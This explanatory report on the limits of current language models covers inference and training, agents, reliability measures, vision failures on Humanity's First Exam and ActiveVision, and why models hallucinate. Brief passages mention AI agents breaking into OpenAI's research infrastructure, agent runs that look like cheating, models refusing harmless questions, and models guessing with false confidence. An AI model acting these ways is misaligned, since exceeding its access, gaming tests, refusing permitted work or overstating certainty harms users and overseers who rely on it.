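# Limits of current large language models: reliability, resource use and dependence on people

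## How does a language model work, and what does it depend on?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given the start of a passage, it computes how likely each possible next piece of text is, and by repeating that step it can answer a question, write a program or draft a mathematical proof. The best-known products of this kind are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Most such models now take images as input too. Arguments about their limits mostly concern how often they fail at tasks they can do, how much hardware and electricity they use, and how much human work they depend on.

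### From a question to an answer

When a user sends a question to a language model, software on a server first cuts the text into tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes parts of words, and replaces each with a number. The request may then wait in a queue, because one installation of a model serves many people. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems* (2025) divides the remaining processing into two phases. In the "prefill" phase, the model processes all the tokens of the question in parallel and produces the first token of the answer. In the "decode" phase, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time, using each new token as input for the next, until a special token marks the end.

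Each step is arithmetic. The model contains a very large set of numbers called weights, more than a trillion in some cases. The computer multiplies the tokens' numerical representations by these weights, layer after layer, and the last layer produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. For the Australian question, nearly all the probability should fall on "Canberra", with a little on "Sydney". The software then picks a token, usually with some element of chance, so the same question can get different answers.

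Running a finished model in this way is called inference. It normally happens in a data centre, on accelerators, chips such as GPUs that suit this kind of multiplication. Prefill multiplies whole matrices together, which *APT-LLM* (2025) describes as a good fit for a GPU's parallel circuits. Decode has much less work to do in parallel because each step produces only one token per request, yet each token requires access to all the model's weights, according to *Breaking the Boundaries of Long-Context LLM Inference* (2025). (Many recent models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, but the full set still has to sit in memory.) The speed of decoding therefore depends largely on how fast the chips can fetch numbers from memory. Large data centres often run prefill and decode on separate machines for this reason, as *HyPAIC* (2026) notes. They also keep a cache of intermediate results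 for earlier tokens, which avoids repeated work but takes up more memory as a conversation grows.

Long answers therefore take a lot of computing, and many answers are longer than they look, because current models often write out working before the visible reply that the user may never see. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. With reasoning effort set high, the average working ranged from 204 tokens per answer for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 13,775 for Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Providers count tokens differently, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but even as rough estimates they show that the computing behind a one-line reply varies widely.

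### Where the weights come from

Training sets the network's weights, which start as random numbers. A training program runs the network on existing text, and at each point the network estimates the probability of the next token. If it gave the true next token a probability *p*, the penalty is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. The program uses calculus to find which direction to change each weight to reduce the penalty, changes every weight slightly in that direction, and repeats the process over trillions of tokens. To predict text well, the network has to learn grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning.

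At this stage, the network continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers train it further on examples of good answers, many written by people, and then on human feedback. Usually, people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) adjusts the model's weights so that it produces more answers that the second network scores highly.

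More recently, developers have put much of their effort into reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model attempts a mathematics or programming problem many times, a program tests the results, and training adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, attributes the gains in coding and mathematics to this method. The method is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, as when a scientist chooses a new line of research. This probably partly explains why models are better at some tasks than others.

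Developers normally leave a model's weights unchanged after training, for practical reasons. All users share one set of weights, so if each conversation altered it, one user's errors or private data could reach another. Training also needs far more memory and computing than inference. New training can damage old skills, and safety tests apply only to the version tested. A model therefore does not learn from yesterday's conversation the way a new employee would. Software can save notes or fetch a web page and add the text to the model's input along with the user's question. This often works well, but the weights stay the same until the developer trains the model again.

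### Agents

A model on its own only produces tokens. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes the usual setup, in which a program called the scaffold gives the model its tools and manages the loop. The model writes a request in a set format, for instance to run code or search a file. The scaffold carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. This repeats until the model's output marks the job as finished or the run reaches a limit on time or tokens.

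*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents. In one task, a simulated shopper wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The agent has the shop's written rules and functions that look up or change orders. The rules allow only one return or exchange per delivered order, so the agent must work out what each option would save the shopper, report both sums (54.04 and 41.64) and then file only the return. A program marks the attempt by comparing the final state of the shop's database with the one correct outcome and checking that both sums appeared in the conversation. Each lookup, message and change requires at least one more pass through prefill and decode.

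### What a running model rests on

The weights are a file. To turn them into a service takes a stack of other things, roughly in this order from the top down:

- software that queues requests, splits text into tokens, runs the agents' tools and coordinates the machines;
- people who write and grade training material, test new versions, repair faults and decide what to release;
- accelerators, with the memory and network equipment that connects them;
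- buildings with cooling, and staff to run them;
- electricity, without a break;
- factories that make the chips and electrical equipment, and the mines that supply those factories, in a supply chain that spans many countries.

A language model depends on software and people as much as on physical equipment. In July 2026, after agents broke into OpenAI's research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a software service that its training relied on, then restored it under tighter restrictions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the computing used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows. Testing also depends on people. METR estimates that the roughly 1,000 agent runs in one of its evaluations should take about a day, but the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks because equipment breaks, tasks need repair and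 human reviewers have to examine runs that look like cheating.

Watts and watt-hours are easy to confuse. A watt is a rate of energy use, and a watt-hour (Wh) is an amount: the energy a one-watt device uses in an hour. A 1,000-watt heater that runs for half an hour uses 500 Wh. A leading accelerator also draws about 1,000 watts, and at that rate it uses one watt-hour every 3.6 seconds. Operators describe data centres in megawatts (millions of watts) or gigawatts (billions) because they have to secure a continuous rate of supply. The energy used to produce a single answer is an amount, so it is measured in watt-hours. An accelerator usually works on many users' requests at once, so attributing its full draw to one of them gives a figure that is much too high.

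### What models can do in December 2026

The strongest public models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 series, belong to a line of systems that now produce major research. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are spaced. He found it by working with Claude, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Within a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof took months of expert guidance. However, most of the several hundred mathematical results that OpenAI released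 in October came from a single prompt, according to press coverage that Torres (2026) summarises in *No. 035*.

OpenAI reported in September that its agents could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also reported that people still set the priorities, and that more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. METR published new measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

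### Capability and reliability

Those achievements show capability, which is what a model can do at least some of the time. Reliability is how consistently the model does it, across repeated attempts and small changes to the task. A pocket calculator, for example, has very little capability but is extremely reliable within its range. The same models that contribute to research mathematics still miss some questions that most people find easy, and one success is weak evidence that the next attempt will succeed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller account of reliability, drawn from aviation and nuclear engineering and kept separate from capability. It covers whether a system behaves the same way when run again, whether it copes with a reworded instruction or a faulty tool, whether its confidence helps predict failure, and how much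 damage its failures do.

Researchers use three related measures for repeated attempts. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of success on each independent attempt at a task.

| Measure | What it gives | Formula | Result at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | chance that one attempt succeeds | *p* | 90% |
| pass@8 | chance that at least one of eight succeeds | 1 − (1 − *p*)⁸ | 99.999999% |
| pass^8 | chance that all eight succeed | *p*⁸ | 43% |

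For any number of attempts *k*, these measures are called pass@k and pass^k. The model would need to succeed on 98.7% of single attempts to reach a pass^8 of 90%.

The right measure depends on whether anything can check the output. Yao and colleagues, who introduced pass^k, point out that pass@k came from programming, where automatic tests can pick out the one good attempt. Mathematics with a proof checker is similar, because a proof has to come out right only once and failed drafts use up little besides computing time. A customer-service agent is different, because each customer gets only one attempt and the company needs every attempt to go well.

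Testers estimate these figures from a limited number of runs. If a model succeeds on *c* of *n* runs, the estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs in which every run succeeds. Kelly and colleagues use six runs and groups of four. A model that gets a question right five times out of six has a pass@1 of 83% and a pass@4 of 100%, but a pass^4 of only 33%, because 5 of the 15 groups exclude the failed run. Terms vary slightly between papers. Kelly and colleagues treat pass@4 as the upper limit of capability, while *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses the average success rate per run for capability and applies "reliability" only to tasks completed on every run.

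The 43% in the example is correct only if every task is equally hard for the model, which is not the case in real tests. In 2024 Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o, then a leading model, succeeded on about 61% of single attempts at their retail tasks. If it had had a 61% chance on every task, pass^8 would have been about 2%. They measured about 25%, because the model could do some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever. METR reports the same pattern for an agent using the later GPT-5, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An average success rate can therefore combine tasks the model sometimes fails with tasks it always fails. Retrying, with a good way to check the results, helps only with the first kind.

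## Why do models that solve research problems miss easy questions?

GPT-6 Astra scores 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The same model gets about one answer in thirty wrong on Humanity's First Exam, where a typical task is to count the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. Researchers call this uneven skill a "jagged frontier". The unevenness doesn't simply follow difficulty, since it also appears between kinds of skilled work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* that OpenAI's own research agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involve checking training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software.

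Part of the explanation is that "easy" describes how a task feels to people. Human vision evolved over a very long time, so counting mugs takes almost no conscious effort, while mathematics is recent and most people find it hard. A language model learned mainly from text and then from problems with checkable answers, so there is little reason to expect it to find the same tasks easy or hard as people do. Proof checkers can also weed out failed attempts in mathematics, while a model usually answers an easy question only once, and nothing checks the answer.

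### Choosing the questions

To build Humanity's First Exam, Kelly and colleagues at Google collected social-media posts in which users showed off elementary mistakes by new models. They drew up a list of 23 simple skills, such as counting objects, reading a sign, sorting a list and obeying a formatting rule, and wrote new questions for each. They call these first questions seeds. A seed had to be simple to explain, solvable without expertise, and embarrassing for a model to get wrong. At least one of five then-current models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, also had to get it wrong at least once in four tries.

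The team then wrote variants of each seed that test the same skill at the same difficulty, with different names, a different order of clauses or a different picture. One family uses pictures of words in coloured letters. The seed asks for the colour of the second letter of every word, and the variants ask for the colours of the third letters, the vowels or the second consonants in other phrases. As with the seeds, the team kept a variant only if at least one model got it wrong, this time from a panel of seven. Four people tried each seed, and the team dropped any seed that fewer than three of them solved. It also removed families with ambiguous questions or faulty answer keys. That left 136 families of four, or 544 questions, of which 316 include a picture.

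The team chose these questions because models had failed them, so an error rate of 3% on them should not be read as the error rate for everyday requests. The rate would probably be lower on a random sample of equally simple questions. But the team did not pick the questions to defeat the newest models in particular, since 16 of the 18 models it tested came out after it had finished collecting questions.

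### One answer and sixteen answers

Each model answered every question six times without search or code tools, and Gemini 3.1 Pro marked the answers. From these runs, Kelly and colleagues estimated the chance that a model would get all 16 answers right if it attempted each question in a family four times. The last column of the table gives this chance as the family score.

| Model | One answer right (pass@1) | Four out of four on one question (pass^4) | Sixteen out of sixteen on a family |
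|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The top five models, shown in the first five rows, get 96% to 98% of single answers right, and their family scores average 85.8%. Small differences in single-answer scores become large differences in family scores. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single answers and by 29.4 points on families. A few points of that gap come from refusals, because Anthropic's models sometimes declined to answer harmless questions and the team counted this as a failure. If refusals and other missing answers counted as correct, Opus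 5.5's family score would be 67.4%. The margins of error on the family scores run from about four to eight points, so the order of neighbouring models in the table is uncertain.

### Scattered slips or missing skills?

A model might fail a family because it lacks the skill that the family tests, or because it has the skill and slips on one of the questions. The figures for Gemini 4 Carbon help to separate the two. It has a 93.8% chance of answering a given question correctly four times out of four. If its success on one question were unrelated to its success on the other three, its chance of getting through a whole family would be

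0.938 × 0.938 × 0.938 × 0.938 = 77.4%.

The observed figure, 80.5%, is only slightly higher. If the model had lacked whole skills, such as reading the colours of letters, its failures would have clustered in a few families, and in the extreme case its family score would have stayed close to 93.8%. Failing one question is therefore only a weak sign that a model will fail others of the same kind. For each of the top 12 models, in 61% to 85% of the families with any failure, the model failed on only one question and got the other three right on all six runs.

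The mistakes are scattered across skills, but they tend to recur on the same questions. If each of Gemini 4 Carbon's answers independently had a 95.6% chance of being right, it would get 16 out of 16 only 49% of the time. It does much better than that because its wrong answers are concentrated on certain questions. The pattern is clearest in GPT-6.2 Astra, which solves 97.9% of the 544 questions at least once in four tries and 97.5% every time. Its results therefore vary on very few questions, and it nearly always gets about 11 wrong. Averaged over all 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall in family scores comes from questions that a model missed on all six runs, and the other half from questions with mixed results.

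Different companies' models also tend to fail on the same question. Of four variants of a question about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one. It received 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts, while the other three received 11 in total. Something about that variant is hard for language models in general, although the people who checked it found it clear.

Kelly and colleagues conclude that the leading models rarely lack the capability, because they solve almost every family at least once in 16 tries. This seems a little generous, since a model can pass that test by getting one of a family's four questions right once and failing everything else. It would be more accurate to say that the models have the general skill but fail on particular pictures and wordings, often every time. In those cases, rewording the question or using a different photograph is more likely to help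 than retrying, because the models often solve the other questions in the family.

### What the wrong answers have in common

Most of the errors are failures of visual perception. Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 sort the wrong answers by cause, and it attributed 73% of them to this one. The largest groups were misjudged positions, directions or paths (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounted objects (23%). A second model, Gemini 4 Carbon, assigned the same cause in 84% of cases and found almost the same visual share. People only spot-checked the labels, so the percentages are approximate, but the sorting method is unlikely to account for such a large share.

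In 40% of failures, the model's answer was close, either off by one or wrong in a single element, including 173 of the 303 counting errors. Partly hidden objects, such as overlapping keys on a ring, are a recurring problem. The models evidently take in much of the picture but miss some of the detail.

GPT-6 Astra's results on another test show how much depends on the form of the input. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels, partly by turning each game into a compact set of logical rules. But models receive the games as text. In OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, which describes tests of an earlier model, each action returned a text version of the frame, not an image.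 High scores on ARC-AGI-3 are therefore good evidence that a model can reason about space, but very weak evidence that it can see. On the First Exam, GPT-6 Astra had a family score of 92.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions and 73.9% on vision.

About 8% of the wrong answers have a different cause. The model answers the familiar version of a question when someone has changed an important detail, or it accepts a false premise, which can lead it to state something false with confidence. In the old river-crossing puzzle, for example, a farmer has to ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage in a boat that holds only one at a time, which takes seven crossings. If the boat in the question has room for all three, one crossing is enough, but a model may still answer seven. This is probably because the standard wording appears many times in training text, almost always followed by the standard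 answer. The opening of the puzzle therefore makes that answer very likely, and one altered clause has to outweigh that effect.

The largest models have almost stopped making errors in simple text procedures, such as reordering letters. Kelly and colleagues counted 132 such errors, 111 of them from the smallest, fastest models. In 42 of the 132 cases, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then wrote down a different one.

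### More reasoning helps with text and much less with pictures

Developers let users choose how much working a model writes before it answers. Gemini 4 Carbon averaged 29 tokens of working per question on the low setting and 6,616 on the high setting. The extra working raised its family score on mathematical and rule-following questions from 55.1% to 97.5%. Its score on vision questions went from 66.8% to 69.9%, which is well within the margin of error. Across the 18 models, raising the effort from low to the highest setting improved the average family score by 28.5 points on questions about obeying constraints and by 1.9 points on counting objects.

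The likely reason is that a text question contains everything needed to answer it. A model asked to reverse a word can write out the letters, number them and copy them in the opposite order, using each written step in the next. With a picture, the model reasons from what it has extracted from the image. If it has detected five mugs where there are six, its reasoning starts from the wrong number.

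There are exceptions in both directions. GPT-6.2 Astra's family score on vision rose from 83.7% to 90.2% with more effort, while GPT-6.2 Sol's fell slightly. Gemini 4 Neon did as well overall with an average of 787 tokens of working as with 9,852, so much of its longer working on these questions brought no measurable benefit.

### Would people do better?

People make more mistakes on the exam than its name suggests. Four people tried each seed, with pen and paper or a plain scratchpad but no calculator, search engine or copy-and-paste. On the 136 seeds in the final exam, they got 90.8% of answers right, typically in about a minute per question. The top five models get 96% to 98% of single answers right across the whole exam, so a leading model is more likely than one of these people to answer a given question correctly.

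Selection affected both figures. The team kept only seeds that at least three of the four people solved, which raises the human score; across all 315 candidate seeds, people scored 80.3%. The team also chose questions because older models had failed them, which lowers newer models' scores to the extent that those models share the older ones' weaknesses.

People did not take the test of 16 answers per family, so their family score is unknown. A rough calculation suggests it might not be high. If a person had a 90.8% chance of answering each of four different questions correctly and the errors were independent, they would get all four right 68% of the time on a single pass. This estimate could easily be too low, because someone who knew that one slip would spoil the result would probably double-check, and someone who answered the same question four times might notice an earlier mistake or remember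 the answer. Still, the study does not support the idea that people are perfectly consistent on simple questions while models are not.

It does show that people and models find different things hard. Across 19 types of question, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, so models tended to do worst on the types people did best on. People were least accurate on logical deduction, which models almost always solve. They did very well at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which are among the models' weakest skills. Human errors were often clerical. For example, three of the four people asked to list the capital letters in a sentence left one out or added one. People can also fall for a false premise, and three out of four named a real treaty when asked about an event that never happened.

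The questions that every person solved were no easier for the models. The 18 models averaged 89% accuracy on seeds that all four people solved and 93% on seeds that only three solved. How simple a task looks is therefore a poor guide to whether a user can trust a model with it.

### A harder test of sight

Other researchers have built tests that show a far wider gap in vision. One, BabyVision, has 388 tasks, such as following a line through a maze or spotting a small difference between two patterns. Eighty children also took a comparison test, and most of the leading models of the time scored below the average three-year-old, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*.

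*An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, July 2026) presents ActiveVision, a set of 17 tasks that a person cannot solve at a glance. Some require scanning a whole picture, for example to count the separate loops in a tangle of rope. Others require following a path, such as a chain of arrows, or comparing fine details in different places. A program generates the exact geometry of each puzzle, so the team knows the right answer, and an image generator then redraws it as a realistic scene. The shapes and positions are irregular so that a model can't sum up the picture in a sentence or two and work from that summary instead.

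The test has 17 tasks with five puzzles each, or 85 puzzles in all. GPT-5.5 at its highest effort did best of the six models, but it solved only nine puzzles (10.6%) and none at all in 11 of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 solved three puzzles. Three people who worked through the same 85 puzzles averaged 96.1% and took about half a minute per puzzle. The study is small, so the differences between the models could easily be chance, but sampling error could not plausibly explain the 85-point gap between the best model and the people.

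The models failed in characteristic ways:

- When they counted, they fell further below the true number as the picture became more crowded.
- When they traced a path, they usually went wrong within the first step or two. In 18 full runs of the test, no model completed a single one of the walks that require listing every point or region along the way.
- When they compared two panels, they mostly reported no difference. At medium effort and above, GPT-5.5 missed every real difference in two of the tasks.

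Spending more on reasoning helped little. GPT-5.5's cost per puzzle rose almost a hundredfold between its lowest and highest settings, while its score rose from 2.4% to 10.6%. At the lowest setting, it also scored 2.4% when the researchers left the picture out, so the picture made no measurable difference there.

Zhang and colleagues also tested agents that could write and run their own image-processing code, and these did considerably better. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 solved 24.7%, 37.6% and 50.6% of the puzzles respectively, taking 12 to 15 minutes per puzzle. Code was most useful for comparing shapes, where a script can cut out a template and measure how well it matches. It was much less useful for following paths. Of 25 such puzzles, the GPT-5.5 agent solved one and the Fable 5 agent solved ten. None of the agents solved any of the tangled loops.

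The agents' mistakes had two stages. First, the code made errors on realistic textures. One script treated cracks between cobblestones as lines in a drawing and counted 12 regions instead of 10. Then the agent failed to notice the error. In a maze of hedges, a script treated a shadowed stretch of hedge as an open corridor and drew a route through it. The agent submitted that route, although anyone who looked at the marked-up image would have seen the error.

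### One look at the picture

Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to how these models take in images. Software converts a picture once into a fixed sequence of visual tokens, and the model then reasons in text. Where a person looks next, by contrast, depends on what they have just seen. Someone following a rope through a tangle looks closely at each crossing in turn and goes back if the path stops making sense. If the visual tokens do not preserve which strand passes over which, later reasoning cannot recover that information.

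This explanation fits the finding in both studies that extra reasoning had only a weak effect on picture tasks. It also fits the failures at the very start of a path, which look more like a poor view of the scene than a gradual loss of concentration. But the evidence is indirect. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, a model that takes in a picture once can still shift its attention among the visual tokens as it reasons, so the design alone does not rule out a kind of second look. They also compared finished models rather than two versions of one model that differed only in whether it could look at the picture again.

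The coding agents partly test whether looking again helps. They could crop and enlarge parts of a picture, and they averaged between 18 and 26 image operations per puzzle, but they still missed errors that were plain in their own marked-up images. Looking repeatedly is evidently not enough if the agent reads the image poorly each time. Better image encoding and more training on visual tasks may matter as much as the ability to look again.

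No ActiveVision scores appear to be public yet for the GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude 5.5 models, so the 10.6% describes the models of mid-2026. Scores on the First Exam have risen quickly with newer models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not among the models used to select the questions, had a family score of 54.2%. GPT-6 Astra reached 83.4% and GPT-6.2 Astra 92.4%. On vision questions alone, the family score rose from 30.5% for Claude Fable 5.1 to 62.4% for Claude Fable 5.2, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90.2%.

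ActiveVision scores may not have risen as far. GPT-5.5 got 84.5% of single answers right on the First Exam, even though its own failures had helped to select the questions, but only 10.6% on ActiveVision. A model can therefore do well on one set of easy pictures and fail almost completely on another. Kelly and colleagues expect to keep replacing their questions as models improve. Google launched the exam with a three-week public contest that offers $50,000 in prizes for simple tasks that leading models still get wrong, according to Rojas (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*.

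## Why do models state false things with confidence?

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Other hallucinations contradict the question. In ten trials, the same model counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. The altered river-crossing puzzle in the previous section is a similar case.

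### Calibration and discrimination

A false answer is less dangerous if the model reports low confidence in it. Two properties determine how useful that report is. Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Discrimination is its ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. A model can have good calibration without discrimination, as in this made-up example of two models that answer the same ten questions.

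| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models' result | right | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | right |
| Model A's confidence | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Model B's confidence | 100% | 100% | 40% | 40% | 100% | 40% | 100% | 100% | 40% | 40% |

Both models are calibrated, since each averages 70% confidence and is right seven times out of ten. Checking only Model B's five low-confidence answers will find all three of its errors. Model A's confidence figures don't help locate its errors, and checking five of its answers at random would find 1.5 errors on average.

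Researchers can measure discrimination by letting a model decline the questions it is least sure of and tracking the errors in its remaining answers. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) does this across the whole range, from answering every question to answering almost none. Model B could decline half the questions and make no errors on the other half, while Model A has no basis for choosing which to decline.

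### Why training produces false statements

Errors in the training text cause some hallucinations, but Kalai and colleagues prove that a model would produce them even if every sentence in that text were true. Their proof links writing true statements to recognising them. Take a pool of statements, half of them true and half random falsehoods of the same kind, and use the model to sort them. A statement counts as true if the model gives it a probability above 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of possible falsehoods. Then:

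share of false statements written ≥ 2 × share of the pool sorted wrongly − *V*/*E* − δ

Here *V* is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cut-off and their frequency in the training text. It is normally small after the first stage of training, because reducing this gap lowers the −log *p* penalty.

Suppose a person's birthday never appears in the training text, and the model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the sorting rule rejects every date, including the true one, and gets half the pool wrong. The formula then gives a false-statement rate of at least 99.7%, which agrees with the 364-in-365 chance of naming a wrong date. Models rarely misspell words, by contrast, because spelling follows patterns they can learn.

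The same reasoning gives an estimate of how many facts fall into this gap, using Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a birdwatcher logs 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only one of their species on the list, the next bird has about a 20% chance of being a new species. Similarly, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, about 20% of the birthdays in a similar set of questions will not have appeared in the text at all. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, conclude that a model that has completed only this first stage should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. The full theorem subtracts small terms, which come to about two percentage points with 100 million training examples. Most capital cities appear many times in the text, and models rarely get those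 wrong.

### Why grading rewards guesses

Later training can teach a model to abstain from answering, for example by saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models discourages abstaining. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, and developers use the scores to choose data, methods and which models to release.

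Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right. With no penalty for errors, a guess earns 0.3 points on average and an abstention earns zero, so guessing is better. If a wrong answer costs one point, the guess is worth

0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.4,

and abstaining is better. In general, if a wrong answer costs *L* points, guessing pays only when the chance of being right is above *L*/(1 + *L*).

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Guessing pays above | Expected score of a guess at 30% | Better choice |
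|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.3 | guess |
| 0.25 | 20% | 0.125 | guess |
| 1 | 50% | −0.4 | abstain |
| 3 | 75% | −1.8 | abstain |
| 9 | 90% | −6.0 | abstain |

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* reports a test of how grading affects the scores of four leading models of late 2025, using SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. In one condition, each model answered a question twice, compared the two answers, and abstained if they disagreed. This lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, which would make it look worse on an ordinary leaderboard, but it also reduced wrong answers from about 44% of the questions to about 14%. With a one-point penalty for each error, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.28. The other three models also had lower accuracy but higher scores with the penalty.

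Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question, so that a model can adjust its guessing to the stakes. Without the double check, this raised GPT-5's score under the one-point penalty from 0.05 to 0.18. But all four models were still badly overconfident. When the stated penalty was three or nine points, they scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better to abstain every time.

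### Objections to this account

The proof applies to a model after the first stage of training. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that it sets no minimum hallucination rate for a finished product, because a model that abstains whenever it is unsure need not hallucinate. The explanation of why finished models still hallucinate therefore rests on the argument about grading, for which the evidence is weaker. The SimpleQA experiment shows that accuracy scores favour guessing, but not how much less a model would hallucinate if its developer had trained and selected it under a different grading rule.

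The birthday theorem also simplifies what a fact is by assuming that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and unrelated to any other. Real facts usually come with clues, such as a name that suggests a country or a period. An earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, had a more serious problem. *Innovation* (2026) points out that it defined facts as whatever the source text could contain, so a true statement missing from Wikipedia would be a hallucination for a model trained on Wikipedia. The newer version starts from a set of false statements, which largely avoids this problem.

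Missing knowledge is probably not the whole cause either. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked six fairly old open-weight models about concepts that do not exist. When asked what a concept meant, the models treated it as real 33.4% of the time. When asked whether it existed, they wrongly answered yes only 16.2% of the time. In many cases, then, a model could reject a concept when asked directly but still described it when the question presupposed that it existed. The models that abstained most on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones, so a low hallucination rate can come from general caution rather than an ability to tell real concepts from invented ones.

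Choosing a penalty is hard too, because a wrong capacity limit for a lift matters far more than a wrong acronym, and users rarely say how sure they want a model to be. Still, some influential tests have begun to penalise errors. The *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, now gives accuracy on a set of factual questions 10% of the weight in the company's main ranking and avoiding hallucination another 5%. Under those weights, a model that gets 60% of the questions right and abstains on the rest earns 11 points. If it guessed on the rest and got 30% of those right, it would earn 7.2. Most of the other tests in the ranking don't reward abstaining in this way.

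### How often do models hallucinate?

Published rates for 2026 range from 4% to more than 90%, largely because the tests ask different questions and count answers differently. The factual questions in the Artificial Analysis ranking come from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which has 3,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. Models answer from memory, without search, and another model grades the answers. Artificial Analysis removed questions that most models could already answer, so the remaining ones are much harder than those people ask in everyday use.

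Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that are not fully correct, including partial answers and abstentions. It therefore measures how often a model answers wrongly when it lacks the right answer, not how often it is wrong overall. Readers can calculate both rates for two models from their published scores, to within rounding.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or abstained | Hallucination rate |
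|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |

Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model in early November 2026, but it guessed on most of the questions it could not answer. Gemini 4 Carbon gave fewer right answers but far fewer wrong ones. Carbon is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. Otherwise, Fable 5.1 is better. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

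Hallucination rates on this test have fallen quickly. When the company launched the first version in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. The questions changed in October, so older scores are not directly comparable with those in the table.

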